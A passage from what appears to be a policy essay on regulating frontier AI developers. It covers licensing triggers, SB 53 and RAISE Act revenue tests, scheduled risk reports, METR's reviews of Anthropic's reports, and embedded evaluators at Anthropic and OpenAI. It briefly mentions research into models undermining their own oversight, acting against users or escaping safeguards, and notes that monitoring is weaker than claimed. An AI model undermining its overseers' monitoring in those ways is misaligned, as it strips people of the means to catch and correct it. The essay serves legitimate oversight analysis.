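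An approval regime could require every company above the spending trigger to hold a licence before it trains or runs advanced models. The company knows its own budget, and auditors can check it. The authority can refuse a licence before the first large training run, or could grant one with conditions on security, testing and inspection.

But a licence to operate doesn't settle which models the developer may release. Suppose a developer gets its licence in January because it has good security and competent testers, and in June it makes a model that can break into hospital networks. It could release the model under that licence unless a condition required separate consent. The authority would have to choose a trigger for that condition, again from compute, test scores and measured change. It could threaten to withdraw the licence instead, but it would hesitate to shut down a company with hundreds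 of millions of customers over one release.

A company trigger also misses small firms. The distilled model in the earlier example cost about $1 million to train, a thousandth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure. They acknowledge that dangerous abilities could spread to models far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. A separate scheme might work while only a few such firms exist. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in making power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack. An approval regime that licensed only large developers would therefore still need a capability trigger for everyone else.

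The trigger can also include companies that pose little risk. A firm might spend $1.2 billion on a general-purpose model and still be two years behind the leaders. This mistake is less serious, since few companies spend that much and the authority could review the harmless ones quickly.

A developer might try to stay below the trigger by dividing its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be obvious, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

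### Revenue tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue, counting their affiliates. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue test. The test exempts small start-ups from most duties even if they exceed the compute threshold, which already excludes large companies that don't train frontier models, such as supermarket chains.

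Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a worse guide to danger than research spending. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product yet could train a model using 10<sup>27</sup> operations and still not count as a large developer. A spending trigger would cover it in the year it planned the work.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before it operates there. This is closer to registration than to approval, because the developer does not have to wait for the state to agree. The legislature could turn it into a licence by giving officials the power to refuse.

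A proposal in Lawfare would have a self-regulatory organisation supervise companies directly, under the oversight of a federal agency. The organisation's rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, which could appeal to the agency and then to the courts.

### Reviews at fixed times

SB 53 also requires reports on a schedule. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Fixed dates suit internal use because no public launch marks its beginning. But the developer only has to notify the office and does not need its approval. It could also propose a much longer interval and argue that it was reasonable.

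The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 called for a risk report every three to six months. If the company released a significantly more capable model between reports, it would also publish a discussion of how that model changed the risks.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. These included "Model 2", an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

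Outside reviewers can work to fixed dates too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies didn't have to release or update anything to start the review.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed parts of both Anthropic reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. A staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

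The second report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not give much credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

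The public and private versions differed most on the speed of research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

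METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing it had required official approval, Anthropic would have decided for itself whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 to apply for approval. An authority would need Anthropic's private figures and the power to make that judgement itself.

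METR published this finding on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. Other disclosures, including those owed to investors, came before the next scheduled risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

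### How much can change between reviews

The right interval depends on how fast models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's capability index, which have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

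Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, succeeding half the time, and that this task length used to double every four months. If progress is now s times as fast, the task length after t months has grown by a factor of

2<sup>st/4</sup>

| Pace of progress | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace (s = 1) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
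| s = 1.4 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| s = 1.9 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 52 times |
| s = 2.9 | 4.5 times | 20 times | 416 times |

At the old pace, the model could do 23-hour tasks by the time of a six-month review. At 1.9 times that pace, it could do 58-hour tasks by then, and tasks of about ten working weeks by the time of a yearly review. The model would now change about as much between quarterly reviews as it did between six-monthly reviews before. The authority would need to review it about every nine weeks to keep task length from doubling between reviews.

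The time a review takes also matters. At 1.9 times the old pace, task length would have grown 3.4-fold during the 113 days before METR published its finding about the July models. These figures are illustrative, because METR measured growth on an index, and growth in task length may not have sped up by the same ratio.

The authority could shorten the interval whenever progress accelerated, but it would have to measure progress reliably. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

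The law could turn a schedule into an approval rule by making each approval expire. The company would then need consent to keep training and using its strongest models after, say, 30 June. It couldn't avoid this by renaming an update or splitting up a training run. However, it could finish a much stronger model on 1 July and use it for months before the next review. A refusal that applied to everything the company ran would also deprive customers of products that earlier reviews had found safe. If the refusal covered only certain models, the authority would have to decide which later versions counted as those models.

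### Evaluators inside the companies

Continuous supervision could shorten the delay between a change and its review. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

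METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. This gives METR more freedom than it had in its October review of misalignment risk, which Anthropic had the right to veto, although Anthropic made no redactions.

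METR's study of research speed shows that inside access can be useful even when it is incomplete. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and published their findings a week later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the public could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

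OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff examine training, evaluation and internal deployment for signs that models try to undermine their own oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that covers only OpenAI's own tests of alignment after pretraining.

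Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

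None of these evaluators can approve or forbid anything. If METR's staff concluded that a training run had become dangerous, they could warn managers and later publish their view, but Anthropic would decide whether to continue.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. US agencies station examiners at the largest banks. These examiners learn how their bank works and can notice problems between formal reviews. An evaluator inside an AI company can likewise notice problems without waiting for a new model or a release.

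The main difference is that bank examiners work for agencies with a legal right to see a bank's records and the power to issue binding orders, impose fines and remove executives. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI companies' models, and has staff with close social ties to those companies.

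Gyges wrote this in September, before the new arrangement began, and concluded that METR could not be a meaningful check at all. That conclusion now looks too strong, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and found that the company may have crossed its own threshold months earlier. But the redactions support the narrower point that the company still controls much of what the public can see.

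Publicity also gives the evaluators an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. A critical report can embarrass a company that is about to sell shares, even if nobody can order the company to change. But bank examiners can rely on established measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, while AI evaluators have no comparable measure of danger.

Banks also need separate consent for certain acts, such as mergers, even when examiners work on site. An AI law could combine resident officials with a short list of acts that need approval. It could also let those officials pause a training run or deployment for up to 14 days while the authority decided whether to allow it. The law wouldn't have to define every dangerous change in advance, because work could continue until an official objected. To prevent abuse, it could require written reasons for each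 pause and allow a quick appeal.

Such a power would work only if officials noticed the right changes. A team of six couldn't study every checkpoint at a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does, so it would need automatic alerts, based on test scores and new permissions, to choose which to examine.
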